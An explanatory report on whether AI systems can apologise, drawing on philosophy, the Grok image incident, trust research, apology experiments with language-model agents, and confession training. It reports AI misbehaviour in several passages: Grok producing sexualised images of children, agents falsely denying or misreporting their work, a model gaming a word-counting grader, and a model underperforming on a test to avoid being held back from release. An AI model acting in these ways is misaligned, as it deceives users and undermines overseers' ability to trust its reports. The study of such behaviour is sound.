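Companies and governments also apologise, though they have no feelings of their own. The Canadian government, for example, apologised for the head tax it had imposed on Chinese immigrants, and paid compensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view of such apologies, on which the representative who delivers them doesn't have to feel remorse. On this view, people should judge the institution's sincerity by what it does next, such as changing its practices or making reparations.

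Helmreich's theory in *More than Words* (2013) fits these cases. A victim may already know everything about how the offender feels and still be right to want an apology, so an apology must do more than convey information. Helmreich thinks that apologisers take a stance, in which they treat the victim as someone they owed better and commit themselves to continuing to do so. Their sincerity depends more on their commitments and dispositions than on their emotions. In the game models, by contrast, a costly apology was useful because it gave a partner information.

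If Helmreich is right, a lack of feeling does not by itself prevent an AI system from apologising. But governments and companies have money and people who can understand a complaint, and most AI systems have neither. Some critics also dismiss official apologies as a smoke screen, so not everyone would accept the comparison with governments as support for AI apologies.

An AI system might instead apologise as a spokesperson. A minister with authority to speak for the state can apologise for something that happened fifty years ago without being guilty of it, because the apology is the state's. A company could authorise an AI system in the same way, like the airline employee who apologises for a cancelled flight. This would work even if Magnus and colleagues are right on every point, because the apology would be the company's.

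### Grok's two notes

On 28 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request and posted it on the social network X. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reports that one user then asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. Grok produced a note that expressed deep regret and said that the image broke ethical standards and possibly the law, and that xAI was reviewing the matter. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told people to deal with it.

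Many news outlets reported the first note as an admission. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected their headlines. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and Reuters reported that Grok had blamed lapses in safeguards. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement on the accounts of xAI, Musk or X's safety team.

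X's safety team responded on 3 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) noted that the statement included no apology. In Kureha's terms, the statement was closest to an excuse. The users who asked for such images were responsible, but they had not decided what Grok would refuse.

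Six months earlier, xAI had apologised in its own name after Grok spent 16 hours in July 2025 posting antisemitic messages, some of which praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company said it deeply apologised and blamed outdated code in an update for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The table compares this statement with Grok's first note.

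| Condition | Grok's note about the image | xAI's statement about the antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the act | Gave the date and described the image | Admitted that the posts were "horrific" |
| Accepting responsibility | Cited a failure of safeguards that Grok did not control | Apologised as a company, but emphasised a technical cause |
| Regret | Expressed deep regret, while a different prompt produced defiance | Expressed deep regret |
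| Resolve to change | Mentioned a review by xAI, which had announced none | Described changes that xAI had made |
| Repair | Offered none | Followed the deletion of some posts, with no reported compensation |

xAI made real changes in July 2025. It took Grok offline for a time and revised its instructions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Landes, in *xAI Issues Public Apology After Grok's Antisemitic Meltdown*, adds that the company removed the faulty code. xAI's public statement was far from a categorical apology, but it came from a party that could accept blame and act on it.

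Grok's note did best on the facts. It failed on standing, because nobody at xAI had authorised it, and on resolve, because Grok could not carry out or even confirm the review. It also addressed the "community" rather than the girls or their families. A press officer could draft both a contrite and a defiant statement, but the officer's employer would choose one and issue it as its own. Nobody had chosen between Grok's two notes, so neither committed anyone to anything.

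Reporters had some reason to be confused, since xAI had published its July statement on Grok's own account. The account carried both company statements and whatever text users asked for, and readers could not always tell which was which.

Grok kept producing such images. Several days after the note, it produced at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes, according to a count by *Wired* that Techdirt cites. The New York Times (2026) reported that X then limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and later stopped Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. A sincere apology would have promised changes of this sort, and only the company could make them.

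In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform after the changes. The next month, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026), xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

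An apology from xAI was therefore still missing. On Hieronymi's account, the users who requested the image and the company that let Grok make it had both implied that it is acceptable to treat girls this way. Grok could not withdraw that claim for either of them in its note.

### When a robot's apology misleads people

Kureha described the danger more than two years earlier. People who apologise accept responsibility, which today's robots cannot bear. If a robot apologises, people may blame it and overlook the developers or operators who were at fault. The developers or operators may then feel less pressure to improve the product, and victims may trust a machine that nobody has corrected. Kureha gives the example of a robot that injures a child and promises to do better. An automatic error report to the developers would help only if someone acted on it, and the child could not know whether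 anyone had.

The argument depends on people really holding robots responsible. Kureha cites experiments in which they do so to some degree, though less than with a human. One could reply that people who accept a robot's apology are only playing along, as they do when they watch a film. Kureha answers that people readily deny that robots have feelings but are less reluctant to accept that robots can control themselves and act morally. So they may see a robot's emotions as fictional and still think the robot is partly to blame.

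Kureha thinks some robot apologies are permissible. When the android Erica fails to catch what someone has said, she says she is sorry and asks them to repeat it. Her developers have done nothing seriously wrong, so it matters little if the listener holds Erica responsible. Whether an apology is permissible depends mainly on how badly the people behind the robot have behaved and how far its audience believes that the robot is to blame. Young children need more protection because they may not separate fiction from fact. Kureha contrasts Erica with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that spread hate speech in 2016, and thinks Microsoft was right to apologise itself.

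Kureha also argues that it would be unfair to hold robots to a stricter standard than people, who often apologise for things that are not their fault. In Japan, clients can hire an agency to apologise for them. This argument is the weakest part of the case, because hiring a stranger to apologise can conceal the culprit just as a robot's apology can, and people's tolerance of the practice doesn't make it a good model. Kureha partly agrees, and ends by urging roboticists to question human habits of apology before copying them.

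By Kureha's standards, Grok's note should never have passed for an apology, because the harm was grave and the company had a large share in it. Kureha discusses only developers who make their robots apologise, whereas here a user asked for the apology and journalists spread it. The headlines show that reporters treated Grok as the party answering for the image, but they don't show how many readers stopped blaming xAI. Several countries still opened investigations into the company, and Masnick and Bode report in *grok* that a number of people have sued it.

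### Which conditions an AI system could meet

An AI agent with an accurate log can already meet the factual conditions for an apology. Ruth's agent could say, without offering an excuse, that it cancelled her return ticket, that she had not asked it to, and that this cost her money and broke a rule against acting without permission. These statements are reliable only if the log is accurate and the agent reports it honestly. An agent can fail to do so, as OpenAI's agent did when it falsely denied what it had done.

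A resolve to change requires memory. The agent would have to carry the lesson into later conversations and act on it, and so would any other copy Ruth dealt with. Today the developer usually has to store the lesson or retrain the model to make that possible.

An agent needs permission and money to repair the harm. A company could let the agent rebook Ruth's ticket and pay from a fund. Ruth would get her flight, but the company would bear the cost, so the agent would not be making the kind of sacrifice that deters false apologies.

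The agent can take responsibility only in part. It can identify its own action as the cause of the loss, and it can speak for a company that accepts the blame. To accept blame itself, it would need standing and a lasting identity, which current systems mostly lack.

Whether an AI can feel regret, have sincere intentions or be committed to the principle it broke depends on disputed facts about minds. Theories of apology differ on how much these matter. Nick Smith's standard includes all three. Helmreich's account makes feeling less important but still requires commitment, and philosophers disagree about whether a trained disposition to behave differently could count as commitment. If it could, an AI system with memory and the power to make repairs might one day apologise much as an institution does. If not, the system could still report its mistake accurately and help to put it right, but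 any apology would have to come from the people responsible for the system.

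## What an AI's apology should do to trust, and what it does

Suppose Ruth's booking agent has said sorry for cancelling her return ticket, and a week later she needs another flight. She has to decide whether to use the agent again and how carefully to check its work, whatever philosophers would call its words.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Annette Baier, whose *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) started much of the modern debate, gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his habits. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. On Baier's account, people who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them.

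Richard Holton argued in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. He thinks people who trust someone are ready to feel betrayed if that person lets them down, and grateful if not. This is Strawson's participant attitude applied to reliance. A driver relies on her car to start and may be furious when it doesn't, but she does not normally feel betrayed by it.

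On Katherine Hawley's account (2014), to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Ruth may rely on a neighbour's porch light to find her keys, but he breaks no trust by switching it off, because he never committed to leaving it on.

Each account can support the claim that an AI system may disappoint people but cannot betray them. For Baier, the claim depends on whether the system has any good will towards its users. On Holton's account, Ruth might trust her agent, because trust is an attitude of hers, but she could still be mistaken if she felt betrayed. Tollon, who thinks resentment of current AI is unfitting, would presumably say that she was mistaken. For Hawley, the claim depends on whether the agent has a commitment to Ruth, and *Asymmetric Communication* denies that language models have any commitments.

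Hawley's account also helps identify who could betray Ruth. The company that sold her the agent has commitments to its customers. If the company knew that the agent cancelled tickets without asking and kept selling it, she would have good reason to feel betrayed.

People seem to react less strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong report an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, for both minor and severe errors. The gap was smaller among people who attributed more "experience" to AI, a word psychologists often use for the capacity to feel. The experiment measured negative emotions in general, so it does not show whether anyone felt betrayed.

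### Whether calibrated reliance is enough

Perhaps Ruth needs only calibrated trust in her agent, which rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. The philosophers would call this a kind of reliance rather than trust in any of these senses, and many researchers call it calibrated reliance.

Chu and Huang (2026) define calibrated reliance exactly in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* Someone working with an imperfect partner can delegate a task, check the partner's work, help with it or take over. Their reliance is calibrated when each choice has the lowest expected total cost, counting its effects on later choices. By this definition, checking a reliable partner can be worth it if a mistake would be disastrous, while checking an unreliable one wastes money if the result could not change what anyone does next.

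Chu and Huang tested seven language models on 324 problems for which they could calculate the best choices. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 97% of the problems, while the other models did so in 57% to 82%. Some models detected how well their partner was doing but still chose badly. In one problem, the cheapest policy was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded performance after the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Their caution changed in the right direction but was too high in both cases. People could make the same kind of mistake with an apology if it changes their trust in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

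Reliance is based on a record that mostly covers familiar situations, a weakness that trust in someone's good will may avoid. If Sam finds the road to the airport closed, Ruth expects him to look for another route because he wants her to catch her flight, even if this has never happened before. But her belief in his good will rests largely on how he has treated her. To expect the same of an AI agent, she would need evidence of how it behaves in unforeseen situations, and an apology for an ordinary mistake provides little of that.

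### How much an apology should change a belief

An apology can tell Ruth something about whether the fault that lost her the ticket is still there. Suppose she thinks it as likely as not that the fault is fixed, which is a probability of 0.5. Then the agent apologises. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the belief she should now have:

P(fixed | apology) = P(apology | fixed) × P(fixed) ÷ [P(apology | fixed) × P(fixed) + P(apology | not fixed) × P(not fixed)]

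P(fixed | apology) is the probability that the fault is fixed, given that the agent has apologised. It depends on how often the agent would apologise when the fault is fixed and when it isn't.

If the agent apologises 95% of the time whether or not the fault is fixed, the calculation is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.475) = 0.5, so Ruth learns nothing from the apology about whether the fault is fixed. If it apologises 90% of the time when the fault is fixed and 30% of the time when it isn't, the calculation is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Out of 100 such faults, 50 would be fixed. The agent would apologise for 45 of those and for 15 of the 50 that weren't fixed, so 45 of its 60 apologies would be for fixed faults.

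The table adds a third agent, which apologises more readily when nothing has changed. All three rows start from a belief of 0.5.

| Apologises when fixed | Apologises when not fixed | Belief after an apology | Belief after no apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.67 |

An apology from the third agent should make Ruth slightly more suspicious. The wording matters only if it differs between fixed and unfixed faults, so a moving apology that the agent would produce in either case is no better evidence than a curt one. Ruth's initial estimate matters too. If she had thought there was only a 10% chance that the fault was fixed, an apology from the second agent should raise that to 25%.

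Good performance is also evidence of repair. Suppose an unrepaired fault spoils one booking in ten. An agent with the fault would then have about a 35% chance of making ten good bookings in a row, while a repaired agent would be certain to do so. Ten good bookings would raise Ruth's confidence in the repair from 0.5 to about 0.74, almost as far as the second agent's apology, and twenty would raise it to about 0.89. This assumes that she would notice a spoiled booking.

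Whether she should check the agent's work depends on how much a mistake would cost her. Suppose the agent also orders her groceries, with the same 10% risk of a mistake if the fault remains. Checking an order takes a dollar's worth of her time and catches any problem, and a spoiled order costs her $30. When there is a 50% chance that the fault remains, not checking costs her $1.50 an order on average (0.5 × 0.1 × $30), so she should check. After the second agent's apology, that chance is 25% and the expected loss is $0.75, so she can stop checking. A spoiled flight booking costs her $300, so the expected loss after the apology is still $7.50. By Chu and Huang's standard, the same apology should change how she buys groceries but not how she books flights.

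### What AI agents do after they apologise

These percentages are invented, but researchers can measure something similar. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether language-model agents that apologise go on to cooperate. They paired Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each agent received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received none and its partner received 10.

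The researchers told the agents how a round had ended instead of having them play it, so that every model faced all four possible outcomes equally often. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in no more than 30 words, and picked a reason such as remorse, politeness or repairing trust. Each saw the other's decision before choosing whether to cooperate in the next round. In most games, the researchers also told the agents how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised for it. The researchers ran 8,640 games, including 480 in which an agent could offer compensation.

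GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised when they had defected, whether or not their partner had too, and seldom apologised otherwise. Mistral often apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had exploited it. When it had no information about an earlier round, it apologised every time one agent had exploited the other, whichever agent had defected. Claude was only slightly better than Mistral at distinguishing between exploiting its partner and being exploited. In games with an earlier round, it was 14 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, compared with 95 points for GPT-5.5 and 97 for Gemini. In the version with the harshest penalties, Claude sometimes apologised even after both agents had cooperated.

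An apology was a good sign in some situations and a bad one in others, as the table shows.

| Model and situation | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, after exploiting its partner | 73% | 41% |
| Claude, after both had defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, after its partner had exploited it | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral, after both had defected | 49% | 94% |

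When Claude apologized after defecting, its partner had more reason to expect cooperation. But when Mistral apologized after a round in which both players had defected, its partner had less reason to expect cooperation than if Mistral had said nothing.

After apologising for exploiting their partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%. The apologies added hardly any information, because both models nearly always apologised in that situation, so a partner who knew how they behave could have predicted their cooperation without reading the message. Yet the partners cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini.

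The reasons that agents gave were also a poor guide to what happened next. When an agent had exploited its partner and gave "repair trust" as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's. Confusion may explain some of the mismatch, because the prompts called the two choices Option A and Option B, and Claude sometimes proposed "cooperating" on Option A, which was defection.

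### What compensation added

In the 480 games with compensation, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model took over any points after a round in which it had cooperated, and only Mistral took over points after both agents had defected. The next table covers the 30 games per model in which the agent had exploited its partner.

| Model | Games in which it paid | Average payment | Paying agent then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
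|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 14 | 3.7 points | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral | 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 paid in all but one of its games, which leaves only one game without a payment for comparison. Gemini offers a better comparison. It apologised without paying in 22 games and always cooperated afterwards, but its partner defected in 18 of them. In the eight games in which Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated. The payments may have reassured the partner, but eight games is a very small sample.

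Claude's payments were, if anything, associated with less cooperation. Both agents cooperated in nine of the 16 games in which Claude apologised without paying, but in only three of the 14 in which it paid. Mistral paid every time, and its partner cooperated in one game out of 30.

In the game models, a costly apology keeps cheats out because they lose by making it repeatedly. The payments in this experiment were a much weaker test of an agent's intentions, because the experiment ended after one more choice and the transferred points had no later effect.

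The agents also chose whether to apologise and whether to pay, so the results show which behaviours occurred together but not what caused them. For example, Claude apologised for exploiting its partner in about 70% of games when both agents had apologised for the earlier round, but in 23% when only Claude had. The friendlier history could have led it both to apologise and to cooperate. In that case, instructing Claude to apologise more often might not make it more cooperative. To find out, researchers would have to assign apologies at random.

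A partner who only wants to predict what Claude will do next can use an association between its apologies and its later behavior, even if the apologies don't cause that behavior. But the prediction may fail in other circumstances, such as a long series of games or a series between different models.

### Robots that fail more than once

Research on how people respond to machines' apologies began with robots. Researchers compared four ways a robot might respond after a failure: apologising, denying the failure, explaining it or promising to do better. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for all four. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, cite evidence that individual users' attitudes also affect how well these responses work.

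When Esterwood and Robert tested the four responses over several robot failures, none restored trust to its original level, although the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* describes an experiment in which 240 people were less forgiving after a robot had made several mistakes.

People who stop forgiving such a robot are behaving sensibly by the standard of Bayes' rule. If Ruth's agent cancels another ticket without asking, she learns that the fault was not fixed and that the agent apologises even when nothing has changed, so she should give its next apology less weight. A broken promise is likewise a reason to give its later promises less weight.

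Researchers also distinguish failures of competence, where a machine or person couldn't do something, from failures of integrity, where they were dishonest or ignored a principle they were supposed to follow. *When Robots Say No* reports that Sebo and colleagues found an apology can help if people put a robot's error down to a lack of competence. In a navigation task by Bai and Chen, attributing the error to outside circumstances restored the most trust, and attributing it to a lack of integrity restored the least.

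It is reasonable to treat the two kinds of failure differently, because a lie about something important is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mistake is of incompetence. Competent people make occasional mistakes, but honest people seldom tell such lies. A lie also gives the listener less reason to believe the apology that follows.

### Which apologies people prefer

Language models can produce much more varied apologies than those robots could. *Who's Sorry Now* compared three kinds in an experiment with 162 people. A rote apology just said sorry. An explanatory one added how the mistake happened, and an empathic one described the harm the mistake might have done. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice and repeatedly chose between two apologies.

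The chatbot made three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who was interested in engineering, it gave her a reference to an article that did not exist, and it got the time of a reservation wrong. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they preferred empathic ones for the biased career advice and had no clear preference for the invented article.

The participants also said how much they would trust a chatbot to be right next time after each mistake. They would trust it more after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented article. This may be because the wrong time looks most like a simple failure of competence, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

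People can prefer an apology without having reason to believe it. The chatbot corrected itself in every version, and Alice was always satisfied. In the explanatory apology for the invented article, the chatbot said it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, and then recommended another article. If that explanation was true, Alice had the same reason to doubt the new reference as the old one. She could have taken the explanation as a reason to look the new article up, but the experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it made them check.

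### When trust rises and reliability does not

Experiments on apologies usually vary a machine's response to an error but not its ability, so any extra trust that one wording produces does not reflect greater reliability. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people dealt with AI agents that made errors. They judged agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely to be more likeable and more intelligent than agents that blamed others, although accepting blame does not make an agent more intelligent.

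Turel and Cui (2026) measured reliance more directly, by how far people moved their own estimates towards an adviser's. Participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate advice, made a noticeable error, and then either apologised or said nothing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the study, reliance fell by 0.45 after an AI adviser erred and apologised, compared with 0.34 after a human did.

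A plain apology from the AI system did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence. The participants were arguably right to ignore it, because it gave them no reason to think the system had improved.

Explanations had more effect, at least when people were estimating weights. Reliance recovered more when the explanation cited an external cause, such as the AI system not having received information about similar images, than when it cited features the system did not yet support. But neither explanation included any claim that the problem had been fixed. A system that lacks information about a certain kind of image will probably fail on the next image of that kind, no matter who should have supplied the information. The apology made people more willing to follow the system's advice without giving them any evidence that the advice had improved.

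Other experiments have produced conflicting results about where a machine should place the blame. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (Kim and Song, 2021), 193 people played an investment game with an AI adviser. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, a human-like adviser restored more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like one did better by blaming its circumstances. Knowing which explanation people will accept does not help them judge whether it is true.

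According to OwnYourAI, Turel and Cui suggest that an AI system might sometimes be justified in falsely blaming outside causes, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid in a dangerous situation. Calm may well be valuable there, but a false explanation could also lead someone to follow a faulty aid when they should be looking for another way to navigate, and relying on it too much would then be very dangerous.

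### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

An apology usually follows a mistake that someone has noticed, and people often fail to notice an AI system's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of these with GPT-4.5, an older model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

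In the first two experiments, the student was unsure about the fifth question. In the third, the student had answered it correctly and with great confidence, so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded the student in the fifth conversation.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students who learned the right answer after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
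| Unsure students who did not | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students who learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied less on an assistant that had misled them, though it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Students who did not learn them treated good and bad assistants much alike, and the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Their trust started high and fell only when they had evidence that the assistant was wrong.

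Jones and colleagues did not test apologies, but their results are relevant to how much people can learn from an agent's record. Ruth can count ten good bookings as evidence only if she would notice a bad one. If she never compares fares, for instance, an agent that always overcharges her will seem to have a perfect record and will never have to apologise.

Conversation can also make an AI system more persuasive without making it more accurate. In the third experiment, assistants that discussed the question persuaded students 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a bare message stating an answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar finding by Liao and Sundar, in which participants put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the information was badly wrong. A friendly, detailed apology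 might therefore raise trust partly through its style, though neither study tested this.

Even students who saw the right answers and noticed the assistant's frequent failures could not tell whether it lacked competence or integrity. On a scale from 1 to 7, those whose assistant had always been wrong rated honest error as an explanation at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. An apology usually presents a failure as a mistake, and people in their position would have little way of knowing when that was false.

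## Designing apologies and commitments for AI systems

When a system calls its failure a mistake, users learn little if they can't tell whether the failure was deliberate. An apology is more useful if it contains statements the user can check. Designers should therefore start with the error report and then decide whether anyone should apologize.

### When to say sorry and when only to report

If a system mishears a word and nothing is lost, a quick "sorry" does no harm except that users learn to skip over the word.

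If the user is mistaken, the system should explain why and not apologise. If it apologises whether or not it is at fault, users can't learn from an apology whether it made a mistake. Some users will find the system stubborn, and it will sometimes be wrong about who made the mistake, so it should show its evidence.

If someone has lost money, data or a day's work, the system should report the error and leave the apology to the company, unless the company has authorised it to apologise in the company's name. Kureha worried that a robot's own apology for a grave harm draws blame away from the people at fault. However, a plain report can seem cold.

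An error report needs four things:

- *What happened.* It should give the action, the time and everything affected, including damage the user has not noticed yet.
- *The cause, if anyone knows it.* The system should mark its own explanation as a guess until someone has checked it.
- *What has changed, and what hasn't.* A user deciding whether to rely on the system again needs both.
- *Who is responsible and how to reach them.* This should be a person or team with the power to put things right.

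Agents sometimes get even the first item wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, for example by claiming to have run checks that they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading final reports about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. A company should therefore compare an agent's report with a log the agent can't edit.

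Developers can report their own failures in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Outsiders can use a list like that to hold a company accountable. But lawyers may object to an early admission of fault, and some details could help attackers.

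### Act-Assess-Apologise

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, proposed what they describe as the first framework for an agent that works out for itself when to apologise. It has three stages, which repeat after every action:

1. *Act.* The agent does something.
2. *Assess.* It looks for a negative reaction from the user and checks whether its recent actions could have caused one.
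3. *Apologise.* If they could have, it says what it thinks upset the user and changes its priorities to avoid doing it again.

They tested this on a simulated robot in a living room. The robot had to collect some rubbish and return home without leaving a table out of place or running over the cat's tail. It gained 50 points for finishing, lost 1 for each step and lost 50 for each kind of harm. In both room layouts, the robot could not finish the job without causing at least one of these harms.

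The robot first practised for 4,000 rounds under eight sets of priorities. Each set gave a minimum score for the job, the table and the cat. A minimum could be so low that the robot always met it, and so in effect ignored that goal, or high enough that the robot had to work for it. The robot tried to meet the minimums in order and then to raise its scores further. After practice, Harland and colleagues switched off learning. An apology changed only the minimums, so the robot moved to a different behaviour it already knew.

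This approach worked well when the simulated user cared about only one thing. In the second layout, with a user who cared only about the cat, the robot went from always running over the tail to never doing so in six of the eight starting set-ups, though it left the table out of place instead. In the first layout, with a user who cared only about the table, it often avoided disturbing the table by failing to finish the job. Harland and colleagues think it is right to abandon a task when the harm would be serious, but a user whose room is left messy might disagree.

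The method failed when the user in the second layout minded both. The robot identified what it had done wrong 99% of the time, but it kept running over the cat's tail and apologised in all 800 test rounds. Once it had given the cat priority, it honestly admitted in its scripted apology that it could not improve further, but this did not protect the cat.

The robot could also see the user's mood perfectly, and nothing but the robot ever upset the user. Real people frown for other reasons, and they often don't react to harm because they haven't noticed it. An agent that waits for a complaint will never apologise for deleting a file that nobody has missed. For today's agents, checking the log would be a better trigger for an apology than the user's reaction.

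Researchers have since adapted one system to users with different values by using similar switching between learned behaviours. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of work on the subject, still described the field as in its infancy.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method that does not depend on anyone complaining. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession". The model must list every instruction and constraint the answer should have met, including implied ones, say whether the answer met each of them, and list anything it was unsure about. A separate grading model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

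A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps its reward for the answer and receives another for admitting it cheated. A small training run that Google reported in October 2026 gives some support for this leniency, because the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned when the penalty for them also applied to its written reasoning.

The grading model can make mistakes, so a false confession might also earn a reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honest confessions to earn more. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. Training will then favour cheating. In its confession, however, the model can show how it cheated, which is easy to do and verify. If the grader accepts false confessions half the time and honest ones more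 often, honesty earns more reward. The argument depends on the truth being easier to support than a lie, which is more likely for blatant cheating than for subtle failures.

In one experiment, a model's confessions became more accurate even as it learned to cheat. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the grader more and more often. The same grader scored the confessions, but the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

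OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't report it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed them. If it had broken its instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have left a fifth of its failures unreported. OpenAI found that nearly all the unreported failures came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. But a model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise, and a customer needs to hear about those mistakes too.

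In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a high score would prevent its release. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid being held back from release. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the motive.

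In many of the tests that compared confessions with the reasoning the model writes before it answers, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions they examined, before or after training, so the model may just have become more thorough. In a small reproduction with a much weaker model, confessions stayed honest under mild pressure to look good. But when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. The company that deploys a model usually writes that prompt, so customers would need some assurance that it contains no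 such order.

In related work, Li (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, reports that models trained to admit factual mistakes also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. Detection scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for a model without this training, which lied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the training causes the model to make more factual mistakes on some kinds of question. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that problem by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on, which is switched off while the model does its main work.

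A confession is addressed to the developer, who can use it to find faults. Someone would have to check it against the log and add what the company is doing about the problem before it could serve as a report for a customer.

### What robotics took from joint commitment

Unlike an apology, which addresses a past failure, a commitment tells people in advance what they may count on. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) drew on Gilbert and other philosophers to plan how a robot should manage its commitments. Their example was Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham established commitments at the start of a tour but hardly attended to them along the way.

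People can predict that a robot will do something without being entitled to demand it. Some philosophers draw a similar distinction between reliance and trust. A commitment lets people make demands, so a robot that makes one has to deal with their complaints as well as their predictions.

In their plan, the visitor should follow the robot, and the robot should match the visitor's pace. The robot needs to do several things:

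- *Signal.* It asks the visitor to follow and offers to go faster or slower. On the way, it makes small movements to show that it is still attending to the visitor.
- *Monitor.* It checks that the visitor is still following.
- *React.* If the visitor stops, it stops too and looks back. If the robot has gone too fast and the visitor calls "Wait for me!", it apologises.
- *Repair.* It asks the visitor whether everything is all right, or it slows down.

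The robot would notice the problem, apologise, and then correct it, so apologising without changing its speed would be incomplete. Fernandez Castro and colleagues had not yet built the system, so their paper has no evidence of how visitors would respond.

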